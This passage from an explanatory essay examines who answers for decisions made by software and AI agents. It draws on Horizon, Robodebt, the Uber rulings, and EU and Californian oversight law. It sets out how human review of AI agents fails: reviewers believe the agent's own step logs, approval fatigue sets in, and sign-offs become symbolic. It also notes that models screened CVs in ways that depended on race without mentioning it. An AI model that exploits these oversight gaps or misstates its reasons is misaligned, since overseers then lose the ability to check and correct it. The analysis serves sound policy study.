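METR had the time and skill to question its records, but a defendant in a criminal court may have neither, as managers of British post office branches found. From 1999 the Post Office gave them Horizon, an accounting system that the technology company Fujitsu supplied and ran. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office made the manager pay the difference, and it prosecuted hundreds of managers for theft or false accounting. Together with other prosecutors, it obtained more than 900 convictions.

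In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000, and a judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Her lawyers had argued that Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, might be wrong, and had asked for data from it that the Post Office would not hand over. Horizon's figures were detailed, consistent and up to date, and to the jury they must have looked much more reliable than the memory of somebody accused of theft.

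Nine years later, in a civil case brought by 555 branch managers, the High Court found that errors in Horizon could make accounts show shortfalls that didn't exist. The judge, Peter Fraser, held that the original version was "not remotely robust". He also found that Fujitsu's staff could alter a branch's accounts from a distance without the manager knowing, which the Post Office had long denied. Some entries in a manager's name might therefore have been made by someone else. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute.

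The law of evidence had made these convictions easier to get. A 1984 Act required prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record to show that the computer was working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought this rule burdensome and largely pointless, and Parliament repealed it with effect from 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. That presumption is reasonable for traffic lights, but Horizon was a large accounting system, and the evidence of its faults was in Fujitsu's own error logs. Misra had never seen those logs, so she couldn't use them to challenge the presumption.

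In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases. It wanted to separate the output of systems like Horizon from everyday digital material such as text messages, because requiring proof that every phone was working would slow ordinary trials. The presumption was still in force when the consultation closed that April. The barrister Paul Marshall and several computer scientists had already proposed a middle course. A party relying on a computer system would have to disclose its known faults and audit results early in the case. If these disclosures gave grounds for doubt, that party would have to prove the system was reliable.

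A worker dismissed or a supplier cheated by an AI-run firm would be in much the same position as Misra. The firm would hold the activity logs, the logs would look complete, and the worker or supplier would have to find the fault in them without METR's six days on the premises or its computing budget. Rules on what a firm must keep, like those in the Delaware draft, solve only part of this problem. Under Marshall's approach, the firm would also have to disclose how often its agents make the kind of mistake in dispute, which model and instructions they were using at the time, and whether anyone, human or AI, could have altered the log.

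## Whether a human who signs off can answer for a machine's decision

A firm could have a named person approve its agents' decisions and answer for them, so that a dismissed worker wouldn't have to search through its logs. Human sign-off requires a person to approve, or be able to override, a machine's decision. Andon Labs did something similar when its staff reviewed Luna's recommendation and then dismissed the worker themselves.

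To answer for a decision, the person who signs needs to know what the agent decided and why. They also need enough time to examine the decision, the competence to judge it and the power to change it. The staff at Andon Labs probably met all of these conditions. They had a single dismissal to consider, they could look up the 17 late shifts, any employer could judge the question, and only they could end the employment. An employee who approves an agent's refunds all day, with a queue to clear by five o'clock, may meet almost none of these conditions.

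Lawmakers have often required human sign-off without asking whether people can oversee algorithms reliably. Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. For example, the EU's data protection law restricted significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and Canada required a human to make the final decision when federal agencies used high-risk systems. Green compared these policies with research on how people work with algorithms, the vast majority of which suggested people couldn't supervise them reliably. Green also thought the policies did harm, because the promise of a human check made it easier to adopt a bad algorithm and gave the agency somebody junior to blame. Green proposed requiring agencies to publish evidence that their planned oversight works, and to win public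 approval, before using an algorithm.

Many of the algorithms Green had in mind produced a single prediction, such as a defendant's risk score, but someone reviewing an AI agent's work has far more to read.

### Knowing what the agent did

A reviewer usually learns what an agent did from the agent's own account of it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people supervise Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser and displays a running list of its steps. One participant had it add side dishes to a pizza order. The list showed three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but there were only two. In another task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Participants and the agent together got this wrong in ten of twelve attempts. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues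 argue that the standard approach of describing and summarising an agent's steps creates "an illusion of accountability".

The researchers then built a better display, which broke each task into requirements, marked whether the agent had met each one and linked it to the evidence. Twelve people each judged eight finished tasks, half of them with wrong answers, using the old display for four and the new one for four. They were right 73% of the time with the old display and 77% with the new one, a difference too small to mean much with twelve people. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, but they were more confident in those mistakes with the new one, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. A green tick beside a requirement may have reassured them, although it showed only that the requirement was met according to the agent's own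 record.

People may also neglect better evidence when they have it. This is part of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computer that usually alerted them when they needed to act. When the computer failed to alert them, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. The gauges were accurate throughout, but the students with the computer had stopped watching them closely.

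Automation bias does not appear in every setting. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran two experiments with about 1,500 people in the Netherlands and found them no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same one from a human expert. Some apparent deference to machines may therefore be deference to advice from any source. Such deference would still be a problem in an AI-run firm, where nearly all the advice comes from machines.

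### Finding the time

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how long people spend on an agent's work when they catch its mistakes and when they miss them. Thirty-six people who knew some of the programming language Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made an automatic check fail, and in two it had a silent fault that passed the check. Everyone's instructions included a warning that the check covered only basic functions.

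Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults, or 39%. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they failed. Some of the extra time went on repairing the code, so the gap overstates the extra time needed to notice the fault. Asking participants whether they were sure would not have helped much, because in 34 of the 43 failures they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

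Suppose a firm's AI agents make 2,000 decisions a day that somebody should review, and each reviewer can concentrate for six hours, or 360 minutes. At 4 minutes each, about the time people took to judge a finished task in the Magentic-UI experiment, the reviews take 8,000 minutes and the firm needs 23 reviewers. At 11 minutes each, it needs 62. The last column of the table shows what happens if the firm employs only five.

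| Decisions per day | Minutes per review | Reviewers needed for all | Share examined by five reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4 | 23 | 22.5% |
| 2,000 | 11 | 62 | 8.2% |
| 20,000 | 4 | 223 | 2.3% |
| 20,000 | 11 | 612 | 0.8% |

If the five reviewers must sign everything, they have 54 seconds per decision when there are 2,000 decisions and about five seconds when there are 20,000. If they instead examine a random 22.5% properly but catch only 39% of the errors in that sample, the same share of silent faults that the programmers caught, they catch about 9% of all the errors. The firm also has little reason to hire the other 18 reviewers, since it probably bought the agents to save on staff.

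The firm could instead review only the decisions that matter most. Reid and colleagues suggest letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and sending people those that are irreversible, unusual or likely to do serious harm. They would also cap each reviewer's load and pause less important agents when the queue grows too long. If 100 of the 2,000 decisions are serious, four people can spend 11 minutes on each. The fifth could check a random sample of the rest, which the firm would need anyway to find out whether it was sorting decisions correctly.

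Managers have never examined most of what their staff do. In Weber's hierarchy, a tax inspector who seizes cattle answers for the seizure, and the inspector's superior answers for supervising the inspector. Even if nobody examines most of the decisions at an AI-run firm, a person there could similarly answer for how the firm set up its agents, which decisions it sent for review and what it did about known errors. But the firm has no equivalent of the inspector, who could explain the particular case.

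### Staying competent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A firm therefore can't assume that staff it has taught to use agents can check the agents' work.

Using agents may also erode the skill that checking requires. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator must take over when the machine can't handle a situation. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot switched off. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

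Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the same thing is happening to people who supervise AI agents. Agents ask for permission so often that their users develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading what they approve. Users also get less practice at the underlying work, and beginners may never learn it. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI." *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, not an experiment, and the evidence of lasting skill loss is still early. The paper's proposed remedies include rotating reviewers, training them to notice their own fatigue, and designing interfaces that slow people down at important points.

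Reid and colleagues propose reserving some decisions for people, to keep them in practice, and planting known errors in the queue to test whether reviewers catch them. The programming experiment gives some support for planting errors. After participants saw how their first three programs had actually performed, the share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may explain part of that. Vigilance seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. If that result holds up beyond this small sample, a firm would have to plant errors often.

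Most of these findings come from volunteers doing artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that research on oversight consists largely of conceptual arguments and experiments like these, and so rarely examines what overseers do at work. A payroll manager who could lose her job over a mistake may check more carefully than a volunteer, but her attention may also fade because she has to do it every day.

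As agents improve, there will be more decisions that no available reviewer can judge better than the agent. An analysis of 106 experiments, cited by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. An override by a less competent reviewer could therefore make the decision worse. The person who signs doesn't have to outperform the agent to be accountable, but they must understand the decision well enough to defend it under questioning, because otherwise the forum can punish them but can't get an explanation from them.

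### Blame without control

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open and was draining cooling water, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered. The operators relied on a misleading reading, concluded that there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. A front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error. The plant's managers had known for weeks that filters were clogging but kept the reactor running.

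*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the accident to explain a pattern in how people assign blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the system and the people who designed and managed it. The operators made mistakes, but the reports that concentrated on them drew attention away from whoever designed the control room and whoever decided not to stop for repairs.

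Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The driver had been streaming a television programme on a phone and so deserved some of the blame. But Uber had chosen to rely on one person watching a car that needed help only occasionally, and Bainbridge had explained decades earlier why people are bad at that job.

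An AI-run firm could cheaply create a moral crumple zone by hiring one compliance officer to sign all 2,000 of its daily decisions. The officer would have about eleven seconds for each. If a decision caused harm, the firm could show a court the officer's signature, and the officer could lose the job. The officer might have full authority to reject any decision, but that authority would be of little use without time to find out which ones to reject. On the railways, McCallum's rule was to give each person enough power to carry out their share of the work. A court that applied this rule to the firm would ask who had set the officer's workload.

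### Executives who keep their titles

The chief executive may also be someone who signs without really deciding. Some writers on AI call this an "implicit handoff". The executive keeps the title and still meets investors and regulators, but AI drafts the letters, plans the strategy and prepares the executive for the meetings. Employees approve its work with barely a glance, perhaps because it has become so good that their corrections would usually be mistakes. In an explicit handoff, the board openly puts an AI in charge, much as the draft Delaware bill would allow. An implicit handoff is harder for outsiders to see because the organisation chart and the signatures stay the same.

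It would be hard to measure how many companies have begun approving AI decisions without thinking about them, because an approval looks the same on file either way. Better signs would be how long executives spend on each decision and how often they reject one.

Blaming this executive is fairer than blaming the compliance officer, because the executive chose the arrangement and could have paid for people to check the AI's work. Directors also have legal duties to monitor the company. But punishment might change little. If the executive goes to prison, the AI can go on making the same decisions for a successor, just as Weber's officials carried on under whoever replaced their masters. The successor would have a reason to take some of the decisions back, but by then the firm might not employ anyone who knew how to make them.

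### Whether better design would solve it

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, deny that any of this has to happen. They are writing about government agencies, and their term for the danger is an "ethics sink", in which responsibility disappears because people wrongly treat an AI system as able to bear it. AI can't bear it, they argue, because anyone who controls a system can edit or delete whatever aversion to punishment it has. But they think an ethics sink appears only where somebody has designed the institution or the software in a way that allows it, and that such a design is negligent. They set three conditions for using AI:

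1. **Keep clear and just human lines of accountability.** Every outcome must lead back to people who have both room to use their discretion and something to lose. A person in a moral crumple zone has only something to lose.
2. **Ensure that people can verify the system's work.** They don't need to know how it works inside. If an AI system lists the points on which two documents disagree, an official can check the list against the documents.
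3. **Use AI only where it doesn't weaken the agency's two main purposes.** These are carrying out legislation faithfully and keeping government stable over the long term.

The discretion requirement is valuable because it rules out the officer who has eleven seconds per signature, whatever the job description says. The verification requirement is harder to meet than Schmitz and Bryson suggest. They hold that such checking is always feasible if people can read both the laws an agency takes in and the results it produces. But the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* could read both the code and the requirements, and they still missed most of the silent faults. Schmitz and Bryson could fairly reply that a well-designed office would add a second reviewer and better tests, but a private firm with cheaper competitors may not want to pay for them. Schmitz and Bryson concede that good outcomes are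 "by no means a given", and that anyone can easily design a system that destroys its own records.

For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials to find out whether public agencies are ready for agentic AI. The officials came from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency, and all had taken an AI course that Schmitz coordinated. They described specialist units, for matters such as data protection and cybersecurity, that could veto a project. Project teams consulted these units at specific points, such as when a project started or when it used a new kind of data. Once a unit had given its approval, supervision largely stopped.

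One-off approval suits a database better than an agent that acts all day and whose owner may change its model, as Andon Labs did with Luna. The officials often described relations with the compliance units as adversarial, and some had cut down their plans before showing them to those units. Staff outside the digital units had heavy workloads and few technical skills, and saw overseeing imperfect software as one more burden. Projects went better when compliance experts joined the team from the start.

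Schmitz and colleagues conclude that much of the supervision has to move to the departments that use the agents, with some central control remaining. They want separate tools for technical auditors and for officials who know the subject, screens designed with those officials, and oversight that still works when half the process runs on paper or old software. Time, technical skill and the power to say no rarely seem to be found in the same office, though six interviews in one country can't show how common these problems are.

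### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, managing or dismissing workers. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system safely. Before anyone acts on a remote biometric identification, such as a face match, at least two competent people must separately confirm it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

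The firm or agency that uses the system has duties too. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the rule that it must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and must support them. (A worker's right to have a person reconsider a decision afterwards is a separate matter.)

None of these oversight rules applies yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but a law passed that July postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready.

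Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This awareness may not help much, since the programmers who missed most of the silent faults had read a warning that passing the check proved little. Seeing their own results seems to have helped them more.

Together, the two articles cover knowledge, competence and power, but neither limits how many decisions one person may review. The "necessary support" in Article 26 might include enough time, though the Act doesn't say so. A firm with five reviewers for 2,000 decisions a day could therefore claim to comply. A regulator who doubted this claim could ask how long each review took, how often the reviewers overruled the agents, and how many planted errors they had caught.

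## Contesting decisions by algorithmic managers and automated agencies

A person who loses a job or a benefit does not see the oversight that Articles 14 and 26 require inside a firm or agency. To hold the decision-maker to account, that person needs notice of the decision, reasons for it, a hearing before someone who can change it, and a remedy if it was wrong. These elements depend on each other. A worker, for example, needs the reasons to know what to argue against at the hearing, and needs the hearing to dispute them. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that New York could not stop welfare payments until it had told recipients why and let them answer in person.

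### From the counter to the system designer

Dutch students applying for grants once dealt with officials who often knew them personally. These officials estimated the income of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts, and sometimes rang students to ask how their studies were going. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) describe how this changed. They argue that in large agencies, officials who meet the public lost their discretion, meaning some freedom to decide a case one way or another, to the people who designed the computer systems.

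The change took about thirty years. In the "street-level" grants office, officials judged each student. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, and by the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided, and a person considered an application only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a "screen-level" bureaucracy. By 2002 students were entering their own data, and the clerks were disappearing too. In the resulting "system-level" bureaucracy, people design the software, manage the process, and handle questions and complaints, but nobody decides ordinary cases.

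A Dutch police officer could once let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign was missing. From 1990, a camera recorded the car and a computer sent a fixed fine, even if a road sign was missing. At first, the agency that collected the fines did not print its telephone number on them.

The discretion officials used to have was often unfair. One head of the grants department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. Officials also gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Software ignores such details unless someone programs it to consider them. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson in which decisions followed the law better when software supported them fully. Most errors occurred when the software supported only part of the decision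 and officials relied on it too much, an early case of automation bias. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suggest that the screen-level office may be the worst of the three.

But designers also make policy, because somebody has to turn a vague legal term into a condition that a computer can test. The designers of the grants system, for example, built in a reading of the travel expense rules that a court later rejected. A designer's misreading affects everyone whose case the system handles, while an official's affects only the people that official deals with. Software can also be too rigid to account for facts its designers did not foresee.

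Bovens and Zouridis propose that parliaments examine such software much as they do legislation, and that agencies publish the decision rules in it. They also want hardship clauses, which let staff depart from a rule when it produces an unjust result. They accept that agencies can no longer account for every individual decision. Their view that computers had almost perfected the application of the law holds only if the software contains the law, and the Australian government built a system that applied a different rule.

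### Robodebt

Centrelink, the agency that pays Australian unemployment and student benefits, calculates them by the fortnight. Someone who earns nothing in a fortnight can get the full benefit for it, even after earning well earlier in the year. The tax office, however, held only the yearly totals that employers reported. From July 2015, the scheme that became known as Robodebt used those totals to look for overpayments:

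1. A computer compared the tax office's total with the earnings the person had reported to Centrelink.
2. If the two differed, Centrelink asked the person to confirm or correct the tax office's figure.
3. If the person did not reply, or could not produce payslips or bank records, the system spread the total evenly over the period of employment.
4. It treated the result as the person's real earnings in each fortnight, recalculated the benefit and demanded the difference, often with a 10% penalty.

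Centrelink's officers had previously investigated such differences, often by asking the employer for payroll records. Now the recipient had to do that work, sometimes for a job that had ended years earlier.

Suppose a cannery employs a casual worker all year but gives her shifts only in the first 13 fortnights, when she earns A$2,000 a fortnight and claims no benefit. For the next 13 fortnights she has no work, truthfully reports that she earned nothing, and receives a benefit of A$600 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 in a fortnight. She earns A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

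| Per fortnight | Working half of the year | Unemployed half of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due on the averaged figure | Not claimed | A$150 |
| Supposed overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

The system would demand 13 times A$450, or A$5,850, and a 10% penalty would bring this to A$6,435, even though she owes nothing. The amounts are invented, but the scheme calculated debts this way. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same every fortnight, but many people on benefits don't. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the Australian tax year and academic year begin at different times.

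By November 2019 the robodebt scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. A Federal Court judge later put the amount the government had collected at about A$751 million.

In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few months later still said that no change in legislation was needed. Staff who handled the debts also objected, and one compliance officer wrote to the head of her department about the debts. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and the department left it as a draft.

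Hearings outside the department failed in a different way. Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where numerous decisions rejected averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, held that averaging could not prove a debt. Centrelink accepted the loss in that case without appealing. Because decisions at that level were not public, it could keep averaging other recipients' incomes without most of them learning of the ruling. When a nurse, Madeleine Masterton, challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government cancelled it before the court ruled. The government also cancelled the debt of the next challenger, Deanna Amato, but her case continued, and in November 2019 the government conceded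 that her debt had been unlawful.

The government then reduced all debts based on averaging to zero, and Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologised in June 2020, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) records. The government settled a class action the same year and agreed in 2025 to pay victims a further A$475 million.

### What happened to the people responsible

A Royal Commission, an Australian public inquiry that can compel evidence, examined the Robodebt scheme from 2022. It obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government and held 303 hours of hearings, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Its report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a description that Prime Minister Albanese quoted on the day the report was released (Albanese, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). The commission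 also examined why the lawyers, the tribunal, the Ombudsman and the privacy regulator had not stopped the scheme (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023).

Unlike the 9/11 Commission, this inquiry blamed individuals. It found that Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme began, allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask how the legal advice had changed. Morrison rejected the finding. The inquiry also criticised Kathryn Campbell, who had headed the department that ran the scheme, for failing to act on signs that it was unlawful. In a sealed chapter, it recommended referring individuals for civil and criminal action.

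Campbell resigned from another senior government post in July 2023. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. It named only Campbell and her successor, Renée Leon. It could not punish them because both had left the service, but officials who remained faced penalties such as fines and demotion. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. It reversed that decision in February 2025 and opened an investigation, after its inspector criticised how its head had handled a conflict of interest.

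These consequences came late and were mild compared with the harm. But the forum could work out who had received which warning, because the departments employed people who wrote advice, sent emails and could give evidence. An inquiry into a system-level agency still needs such people, even if none of them decided an individual case.

### How much of the failure was software

Robodebt's central calculation was simple division, and Centrelink staff had sometimes averaged incomes by hand before 2015. Officials chose to make averaging routine and to require recipients to disprove the result. They had promised savings in the budget, which made it harder to admit that the debts were false. Software allowed the government to go from reviewing about 20,000 such cases a year to sending as many as 20,000 letters a week, and no officer had to look at a file and notice that a student had worked only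 in the summer.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated at least 26,000 parents as fraudsters between about 2005 and 2019. Many had to repay a whole year's benefits, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. The tax authority used a risk model to choose which applications to check, and from 2013 one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was Dutch. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its use of nationality.

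Software therefore helped to decide whom officials suspected, but people decided what happened next. Investigators treated all the parents at some childcare agencies as suspects, officials insisted that the law required full repayment, and the country's highest administrative court upheld that interpretation until October 2019. The benefits law had no general hardship clause of the kind Bovens and Zouridis had recommended in 2002. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised in 2017 that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate a group of parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice. The government resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry.

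Officials had chosen rules for both schemes that were unjust even when software applied them correctly, so better software would not have fixed either one. An AI agent based on a language model could, however, avoid some of the rigidity that worried Bovens and Zouridis. It could ask the cannery worker which months she had worked and understand her answer, at any hour and in any language. But it might also treat two similar people differently, as the officials at the grants office did. It could cancel the cannery worker's debt only if somebody had given it the power to.

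### How software manages workers

Ride-hailing platforms use algorithms to do a supervisor's job. Uber allocates work through batched matching, which collects requests over a short period and pairs passengers with nearby drivers as a group. Another system sets the price before the trip. Passengers then rate the driver, and drivers with a low average can lose their account. Other software checks for fraud, such as needless detours or trips accepted with no intention of completing them. Ola, a rival, gave drivers a "fraud probability score". It also deducted money automatically when its system classified a ride as invalid (EU Law Analysis, 2021).

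Such tools are also common outside the platforms. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises its survey, published in 2025, of more than 6,000 middle managers in six countries. The survey covered 15 kinds of tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. In the United States, 90% of managers worked at firms that had adopted at least one, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

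These figures include software that only draws up a rota or records working hours, and some of it involves no AI. Only 14% reported tools that penalise poor performance, while 23% reported tools that reward good performance. In the United States, though, more than three-quarters of managers said their firms provided at least ten of the 15 tools.

Most of the managers were satisfied, and 60% thought the tools improved their decisions. But nearly two-thirds of those using the tools reported at least one concern. The most common, at 28%, was that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% said they could not follow the software's logic. A worker who asks one of these managers to explain a decision is unlikely to get a good explanation. Nearly 90% said their firm had some safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or a complaints channel, but the survey did not test whether the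 safeguards worked.

### The Uber and Ola rulings

Four Uber drivers, three in Britain and one in Portugal, lost their accounts after the company accused them of fraud. Software had flagged them, but Uber said its staff then investigated and two employees had to agree before it closed an account. In March 2021 a court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, accepted that people had made the decisions to close the accounts, as WageIndicator's *March 2021* reports.

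On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. Uber's investigators worked in Kraków, and nobody had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. Uber could not give examples or numbers of cases in which its staff had talked to a blocked driver before making a final decision. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, says Uber therefore failed to show that the staff's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* notes that three of the four drivers succeeded. The ruling suggests that a rule requiring two signatures proves little unless the firm also has evidence of what its reviewers did.

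In two related court cases, drivers wanted to know how Uber and Ola managed them. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands* lists the processes that the court found to be automated decisions, including assigning rides, setting prices, rating drivers and calculating fraud scores. The AI Incident Database reproduces the court's reasoning that dynamic pricing applies to every trip, so the decisions together determine what a driver can earn, even if a single fare may not affect anyone much.

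The court ordered Uber to disclose the main factors behind such decisions and their relative weights, in enough detail for drivers to challenge them. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) adds that the company could not use trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining a decision. Six months later, in a case the drivers brought to enforce the ruling, another court found that Uber had not fully complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, an account by the drivers' union.

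### Article 22 and the right to a human

The drivers relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such decisions if a contract requires them, legislation authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, put their case and contest the decision. Another article entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind these decisions.

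The word "solely" left organisations two obvious ways to avoid the rule. They could add a person who approved everything, which the Amsterdam court rejected on the facts, or they could divide the decision between two organisations. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit-rating agency, gave a woman a poor score and a bank refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision, while the bank could not explain the number. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a company that sells dismissal recommendations might be making the decisions itself if employers nearly always follow its recommendations.

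In February 2025 the court clarified what an explanation must contain. An Austrian phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to learn, in terms she could understand, which of her data the system had used and how they had affected the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might help. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed a trade secret, it would have to show the material to a regulator or court, which would decide what she could see.

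Re-running an AI agent's decision with altered facts could supply this kind of explanation. The agent's written reasons might not, since models have screened CVs in ways that depended on race without mentioning it. The right to human intervention is harder for an AI-run firm to meet, because the firm needs somebody who can understand the case and overrule the system. Andon Labs has such people but intends its later organisations to do without them.

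Britain, where most of the Uber and Ola drivers worked, has since relaxed its version of the rule. A 2025 Act allows most fully automated decisions as long as people can still obtain human intervention and contest the result.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive gives the about 43 million people who work through platforms in the EU more specific rights than Article 22 does. Platforms must tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them, and may not process data about their emotional or psychological state. A person must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the platform must give written reasons. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. The people who oversee the systems must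 have the authority to overrule automated decisions, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, but only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of it. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. In Germany, the upper house was still asking the government for a draft bill in the autumn, according to *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026). *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) warns that countries that missed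 the deadline risk fines.

The directive applies only to digital labour platforms. A European shop with an AI manager and two clerks would not be covered, although Article 22 would still apply to the AI's decisions.

### California's vetoed bill

California's legislature passed a broader bill, SB 7, which supporters called the "No Robo Bosses Act", in September 2025. It would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, and required a human reviewer to consider other evidence when the employer relied mainly on the system. Employers would also have had to notify workers that they used such systems. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October, objecting that the notice requirements were unfocused and covered even harmless tools. The OECD's figures partly support this objection, since requiring the same notice for a rota program as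 for a dismissal system produces many unnecessary notices. Jerry McNerney, the state senator behind SB 7, introduced a new version, SB 947, in 2026.

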